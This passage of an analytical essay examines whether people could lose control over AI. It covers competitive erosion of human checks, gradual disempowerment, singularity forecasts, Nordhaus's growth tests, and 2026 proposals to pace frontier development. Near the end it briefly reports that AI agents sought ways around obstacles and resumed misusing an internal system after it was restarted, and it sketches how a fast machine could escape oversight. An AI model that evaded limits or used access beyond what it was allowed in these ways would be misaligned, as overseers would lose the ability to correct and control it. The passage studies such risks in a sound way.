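Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps until it does worse than whatever it replaced, then going back one step. This works only if the organisation has kept the ability to go back. For the office, that means paying to keep 40 clerks in practice for an emergency that may never come, while a competitor saves the money.

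### Two lenders and a slow human check

Competition can remove a safeguard that both competitors would like to keep. For example, at each of two rival lenders, a loan officer reads every application that the software has approved, which takes a day. While both lenders keep this check, each earns $10 million a year.

A lender that drops the check can pay out at once, and if it does so alone, it takes $4 million of profit from its rival. But unchecked lending sometimes causes scandals that frighten customers away from both firms. For each lender without a check, this costs each of the two firms an average of $2 million a year. In millions of dollars, they earn:

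| | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the check** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| **A drops the check** | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If B keeps its check, A earns 12 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If B drops its check, A earns 6 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping it. A therefore earns more without the check whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop their checks and earn 6 each, though they would have earned 10 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here whenever the profit a firm can take from its rival by dropping its check exceeds the damage it does to itself.

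With a penalty of more than $2 million a year for dropping the check, the lenders would keep their checks, pay no penalty and earn $10 million each, so they might well ask for such a law. But if inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed $20 million.

The lenders might also keep their checks without a law if they can watch each other. Suppose each keeps its check until the other drops it, then drops its own for good. A lender that cheats gains $2 million in the first year and loses $4 million in every later year. Cheating therefore loses money on average if each year of competition has more than a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. If one firm expects to win the whole market this year, the threat of later losses won't deter it.

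The numbers also depend on the assumption that the human check only slows a firm down. If the check also improves the service, as Klarna's staff did, a firm may bring it back without any law or agreement. Competition leads firms to remove a human step when customers don't notice its value in time, or when losing it harms other people.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to civilisation. Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The main reason, they argue, is that these systems have always depended on people to function.

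In their example, people can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and customers can pay for it because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, much of that income would no longer reach workers unless governments redistributed it. People would also be less able to steer the economy deliberately. A general strike can stop most of an economy today, but if machines did 95% of the work, it would stop only 5%.

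States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens, and one with automated police would need fewer people to obey its orders. Ideas and customs have needed people to spread them, so a culture that ruined its members could not last. AI systems that write and talk to one another could remove that limit.

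Using one of these systems to repair another, for instance by passing laws to protect wages, may be difficult. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies profiting from AI could spend part of the money on influencing law and public opinion, and so gain still more, even if no machine disobeyed anyone.

People could grow richer while losing influence over the economy. If the economy grew twentyfold while consumers' spending doubled, that spending would fall from 70% of the economy to 7%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people live well but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

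Oil states offer a partial test of whether governments are less democratic when they need their citizens less. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that governments with large oil revenues, which may need their taxpayers less, tend to be less democratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a state's need for its citizens seems to matter, but so do the institutions it has when that need declines.

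Critics dispute other steps in the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption and people steadily lose influence. A war, a chip shortage or angry voters could interrupt either trend. Another objection is that people who own obedient AI systems could use them to defend their interests. This would do little for people who own no AI and have lost the bargaining power of their labour.

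The theory would be easier to judge with good measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the money that AI systems spend without supervision, AI's part in producing culture, and how far lawmaking relies on AI. Only labour's share has a long record. In US businesses outside farming, it fell from about 64% in 2000 to about 54% in 2025, according to a government measure. Most of the fall came before 2015, when AI could do little office work, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

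The shares of web traffic and new code that machines produce are also known for some companies, but they measure activity rather than influence. OpenAI's survey of what its researchers would give up to keep their agents comes closer to measuring dependence, but it covers only one unusual company. Statistical offices do not yet publish regular figures on how much AI spends without supervision or how much lawmakers rely on it, which are the indicators that would best test the theory.

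### Did anyone ever have this control?

Some writers thought people had lost this kind of control long before AI. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that "technique", meaning any method people choose for its efficiency, had begun to determine its own development. He thought people adopt a more efficient method almost automatically once it exists, and only seem to choose it. The two lenders behave as he would expect, but his theory makes it hard to explain why a penalty would change their behaviour.

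The American political theorist Langdon Winner was less fatalistic. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. A school that teaches only what a computer can mark is an example. Winner also suggested disconnecting parts of technological systems on purpose, to learn how people depend on them and whether they want to. CrowdStrike's customers learned how they depended on its software through an unplanned outage, which did more damage than a planned disconnection would have.

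The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a 2010 essay that the feared takeover by inhuman systems had already happened by 1918. Markets and bureaucracies process information on a vast scale, and no one inside them can control them as a whole. Chin and colleagues also cite Lee (2021) for the claim that people never had control and so cannot lose it.

Lee's claim is plausible if control means command of the whole world, but much less plausible for particular goals. Leaded petrol was cheap and made engines run better, yet one country after another banned it for cars because it poisoned people. Algeria, the last to sell it, stopped in 2021. The phase-out is good evidence against Ellul because it shows that humanity had control over this technology. But humanity used that control very slowly, and the last sales ended a century after engineers discovered lead's benefits.

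Shalizi is right that no one controls markets and bureaucracies. But they still depend on people, who can strike, leak documents or refuse an order. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would weaken that restraint, so the existing lack of control over markets and bureaucracies would not make losing control to AI harmless.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take nearly the opposite view to Ellul's. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They ask which trials could safely become faster, since they do not want to keep every such delay. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*,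 that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

Whether institutions can keep setting the pace depends largely on who can skip the slow steps. A drug company cannot beat its rivals by leaving out clinical trials, because regulators would not approve the drug, but a software company can cut back code review whenever it likes. At Anthropic, Claude took over most of the coding within about 15 months. The argument of Kapoor and colleagues is therefore weakest inside the AI companies, which make the technology and are the first to use it. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in their first tests.

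### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the ability to slow development but were not yet asking for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter.

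In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that stronger agents could do far more damage than those in July. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and later an agreement with authoritarian states. Some of this coordination was "legally challenging" without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

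The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the idea within hours. But according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused a slowdown and China's leadership called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two countries did agree that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and none of the four layers limits how fast companies may proceed. At the signing Trump said of the race with China, "you're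 probably not going to have a second place". A competitor who believes this has little reason to hold back now in the hope of cooperation later.

Two more detailed plans followed on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would let the government halt dangerous development. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

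If a company that builds a new model every six months could not start the next until such a wait ended, each cycle would take eight or nine months. By a rough calculation, if each cycle still brought the same gain, METR's time horizon would grow about fivefold a year instead of tenfold. The wait would probably slow progress less than this, because engineers could keep working with older models. Even under a binding law, progress would remain very fast, as Amodei acknowledged in September.

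In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest evolving limits on how far AI's abilities may surpass people's. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Their main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly one divided by the typical probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. A model that typically gives that word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity.

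A shared number would make promises easier to compare, but a company could keep a model's perplexity steady and still train it to be a more effective agent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar proposal a week earlier. His proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

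Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. The lenders have the same problem if neither can see the other's checks. Embedded evaluators could help, but thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access they promised. He also doubts that audits will have any effect unless someone can act on the results.

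Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it down. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. This objection is stronger against audits and risk reports, which can cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, than against the waiting period, which would mainly delay companies with the newest models.

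The companies have also slowed themselves down, which is better evidence than their essays. OpenAI says its halt in September came at "a real competitive cost", and Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day it announced the delay. Although they were recovering from a fall the week before, investors evidently did not consider the delay disastrous.

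By December, none of the proposed limits on pace was binding. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Individual companies can slow down for a few weeks, but nobody can yet slow them all. Eleven weeks is too short to show that governments cannot act, since they usually need years to agree on anything this large. At METR's rate, though, the time horizon grows by about 60% in eleven weeks.

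AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats who want stricter rules take over Congress in January and some Republicans may join them, but Trump still prefers what he calls "self-policing". If the trend holds, by January the best models will be able to complete tasks almost three times as long as those they could complete when the employees published their letter.

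## Forecasts of lost control and what the record can predict

The employees and executives who asked in 2026 for slower AI development acted on a forecast that machines may soon outpace the people who build them. Such forecasts go back to the 1960s, and some included dates that have since passed.

### Sixty years of dated forecasts

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

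In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to then become a runaway "beyond any hope of control", an event he called the Singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted human-level AI by 2029 and, according to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*, a singularity around 2045.

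These forecasts combine claims about how fast computers will be, what they will be able to do, and whether people will still control them. Each can be right or wrong separately:

| Forecast | Subject | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most experts at a 1992 workshop: computers match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years | Speed | Right, on one common estimate |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine probably before 2001 | Capability | Wrong |
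| Vinge: superhuman intelligence within 30 years | Capability | Wrong for 2023, but his outer limit is 2030 |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029, singularity around 2045 | Capability | Not yet due |
| Vinge: a runaway beyond control soon afterwards | Control | Untested |

The first result depends on how much computation a brain does. Nordhaus (2017), in a draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, cites estimates of about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which the American supercomputer Frontier passed in 2022. But a minority at the workshop Vinge describes suspected that the computers of 1992 were as much as ten billion times too slow to match a brain. If they were right, computers are still too slow.

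The delay in building Good's machine is little evidence of what will happen once somebody builds it. If engineers predict that a dam will be finished by 2000 and will then flood a village, and they are still building it in 2026, they got the date wrong, but the village is still at risk. Good himself set a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Vinge also predicted that if no Singularity were coming, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complex work of designing chips. Clock rates did level off then, but the cause was heat, and total computing power kept growing. Someone who had applied his test to clock rates in 2005 would have dismissed the forecast too early.

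### What ten times as much computation buys

Vinge based his date largely on the trend in hardware. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured what such growth achieved in five fields. In each, results improved by a roughly fixed amount whenever computation grew tenfold:

result = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

The gain b was 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go. It was a third of a degree Fahrenheit in three-day temperature forecasts, and 6.7 points on a 100-point scale for predicting protein shapes. For the oil company BP, it was 43 percentage points in the success rate of exploratory offshore wells.

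The US weather agency increased its computing power almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Forecast records start in 1972, and from then on computing power grew about a hundred-million-fold, or eight tenfold steps. At a third of a degree per step, that growth would reduce the average error by 2.7 degrees. The error fell by 2.8 degrees, from 5.8 to 3.0, or roughly half.

Such problems take much more computation as people look further ahead or in finer detail. If a chess player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. A computer a hundred times faster can therefore look two turns further ahead in the same time. Weather models divide the air into boxes, and halving the boxes' length, width and height takes eight times as much computation.

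Sometimes the task also gets harder. If BP's computing power had stayed the same, its success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out. Its computing power grew by about 70% a year, but by the formula that adds only ten points a year.

The protein result comes from only five systems, and the oil result from only one of four companies, because Thompson and colleagues found the data for the other three too sparse or unreliable. Better methods can also substitute for computing speed. A modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have played as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whom IBM needed a supercomputer to beat a few years later.

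The choice of scale also matters. Each tenfold increase in computation adds 242 points to a chess program's rating. A program with that lead should score about 80% against its opponent, so each tenfold increase quadruples the odds. Thompson and colleagues report that chess programs used about 100 million times as much computation in 2019 as in 1957. In that time they went from novice level to far above any human player. Steady gains can decide a contest once they take a machine past the human level, even if each one requires far more computation than the last.

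### A faster dog

Vinge himself doubted that speed was enough. He called a human-like mind that merely ran faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thoughts would add up to any human insight. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh turned this doubt into an objection to the whole idea of a singularity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argues that a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess, so faster computers need not become more intelligent.

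In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, machines design faster machines, which then finish the next design sooner. If the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings takes less than four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + …). In an intelligence explosion, which is Good's idea, each machine designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, though Chalmers thought they would work well together.

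The four-year limit assumes that everything speeds up. If each generation of chips also spends six months in a factory, the cycle can never take less than six months, and computing speed can at most quadruple each year. That would still be extraordinarily fast growth, but it would leave people some time to react.

Walsh is right that speed alone does not produce intelligence. GPT-2 run 9,000 times as fast would only have produced its clumsy sentences faster. But AI developers have since used faster machines for more training, which changes what a program can do. OpenAI used about 9,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-2. Vinge had allowed for such changes, since he thought that speeding up a dog's mind might have a different result if it were "cleverly rewired" first. Walsh's argument is therefore a poor guide to what developers can do with faster machines.

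Even a machine with limited intelligence could escape human control if it acted too quickly for people to intervene, which was Wiener's worry. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Every hour for them would give the prisoner the equivalent of 114 years to think of advice that would also lead to freedom.

### How recent forecasts erred

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

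The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when Todd wrote, and validation could take several years.

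He attributes part of his error to assuming that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would settle halfway between the old pace and the new. Instead, the new pace continued. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. On the curve that AI tends to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a very low score may soon rise rapidly.

Moving every forecast earlier to correct for this would be a mistake, because some forecasts have been too early. Open Philanthropy (2016) found that over-optimism was widespread among the first AI researchers. One of them, Herbert Simon, expected in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. The astrophysicist Piet Hut erred in the other direction in 1997, when he thought it might take another hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, which happened 19 years later.

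Todd covers a short period, mostly measures test scores and revenue, and scores no forecasts about control. His results are a reason to expect that claims like Vinge's will be tested sooner than most people thought, but they don't show whether those claims will turn out to be right. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

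### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If machines were about to take over most human work, economic statistics should show some sign of it. Nordhaus (2021) published tests for such signs and defined a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year.

The tests come from a simple model of growth:

growth of output = α × (growth of capital + growth of its productivity) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

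α measures how strongly output depends on capital, which here means computers and software. Suppose labour is constant, capital grows by 5% a year and its productivity by 10%. Output then grows by 6% a year if α is 0.4 and by 12% if α is 0.8. The extra output pays for more capital, which raises growth again.

Whether α rises depends on how easily firms can replace labour with computers, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, computers take a growing share of all spending as they get cheaper, and economic growth accelerates. If it is below 1, firms still need people for the rest of the work, so the slow growth of labour limits economic growth. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth looked ordinary for decades, then went "off the charts" after about 70 years.

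The 2017 draft gives these results for the United States:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Did the data show it? |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Unclear, since it was close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | No, it peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No, the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
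| Information technology as a rising share of all capital | Yes, but it was more than a century from dominance |
| Hidden productivity gains in industries that use information technology | No |

Newer figures change little. If labour's share of income in US non-farm businesses keeps falling at its average rate since 2000, capital's share will reach 80% around 2110. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), by the American think tank FAI, checks Kurzweil's 2001 forecast, which implied growth of at least 3.5% a year from about 2002. Up to 2024, the US economy exceeded that rate only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Growth was mostly above 3.5% in 2025, but FAI calculates that even a quarter at an annual rate of 5% would be within the normal range, while a quarter at 10% would be outside it.

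Kurzweil replies that official figures miss the value of free products, such as social media. Nordhaus agrees that the figures understate some gains, for instance in mobile phones. But if computers were improving much faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that use them should have shown large unexplained gains, and up to 2014 they did not.

The projected dates are less well supported than the results. Nordhaus extended the current rates in a straight line, although his model implies that they would accelerate. In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson called the work a good standard for future efforts but noted that other economic models of a singularity are possible. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the tests apply a model with very strong assumptions to a small amount of short-term data.

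They also measure growth, not control. Britain's economy grew at an ordinary pace while subpostmasters were being punished for Horizon's mistakes. In principle, output could also double every year while people kept the power to stop that growth.

### "Control has survived every speedup"

The telegraph, the computer and electronic trading all greatly sped up human affairs, and none of them ended people's control over their common future. This does not guarantee that the next speedup will leave that control intact.

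There are too few past cases to give this inference much support. By the same calculation as for the three false missile alarms, even ten great speedups without a general loss of control can't rule out a one-in-four chance of disaster next time. The record is also biased, because a general loss of control might leave nobody to count the cases. For example, if the officers of 1979 had believed their screens, few people would now be left to study the false alarm.

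A better argument is based on how people kept control. After a visible failure, they usually found the cause and added a limit, as when stock exchanges introduced trading pauses and Boeing restricted MCAS. The regulators, engineers and courts that did this still exist and have more experience now, so past cases are a fair guide to future ones of the same kind.

But learning from failures works only if people survive the first one, notice it and finish the repair before a worse one. People have less time to do this with AI agents than they had with aircraft. If a law takes two years to pass and agents keep improving at the rate METR measured, the law will apply to agents that can handle tasks about a hundred times as long as the agents that prompted it could.

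Earlier machines also had narrow tasks and no aims of their own. When the first Lion Air crew switched off the motor that tilted the tail, MCAS had no other way to push the nose down. OpenAI's agents looked for ways around obstacles, and went back to misusing an internal system within about a day of its restart. A limit that would stop a machine like MCAS may therefore not stop one that can search for other ways to act.

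An early reader thought the singularity was only a continuation of past trends. Nordhaus replied that steam and electricity multiplied human work, but the singularity would replace human intelligence. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. Removing the last pilot also matters for control, because one remaining pilot can still refuse an order.

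Steady growth in computing speed can suddenly make a new task possible. Sandberg notes that computers could plan a car journey by the 1990s, because people take minutes to do this and computers could match that pace. Driving requires decisions within seconds, and computers became fast enough for it only around 2006. Decades of faster processors had not put any drivers out of work by then, but that record would have been a bad reason to expect that they never could.

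Pessimists reason from an even smaller sample, the single case of humankind's rise. Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman machines to that event, and wrote that such a machine would be no more our tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The comparison is imperfect because people design and train machines and decide when to switch them on, while rabbits had no such role in the rise of humans.

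Episodes involving the agents of 2026 are the start of a more relevant sample, and so far people have ended every known one. If five of them were serious, the same calculation as before allows a failure rate of up to 45%. The record supports a firmer prediction about older kinds of machine. A trading program without an automatic limit will sooner or later fail as Knight's did, because the causes of that loss have not changed. Developers can enlarge the sample for agents by repeatedly trying to stop them in tests and recording how often they look for a way to avoid being stopped.
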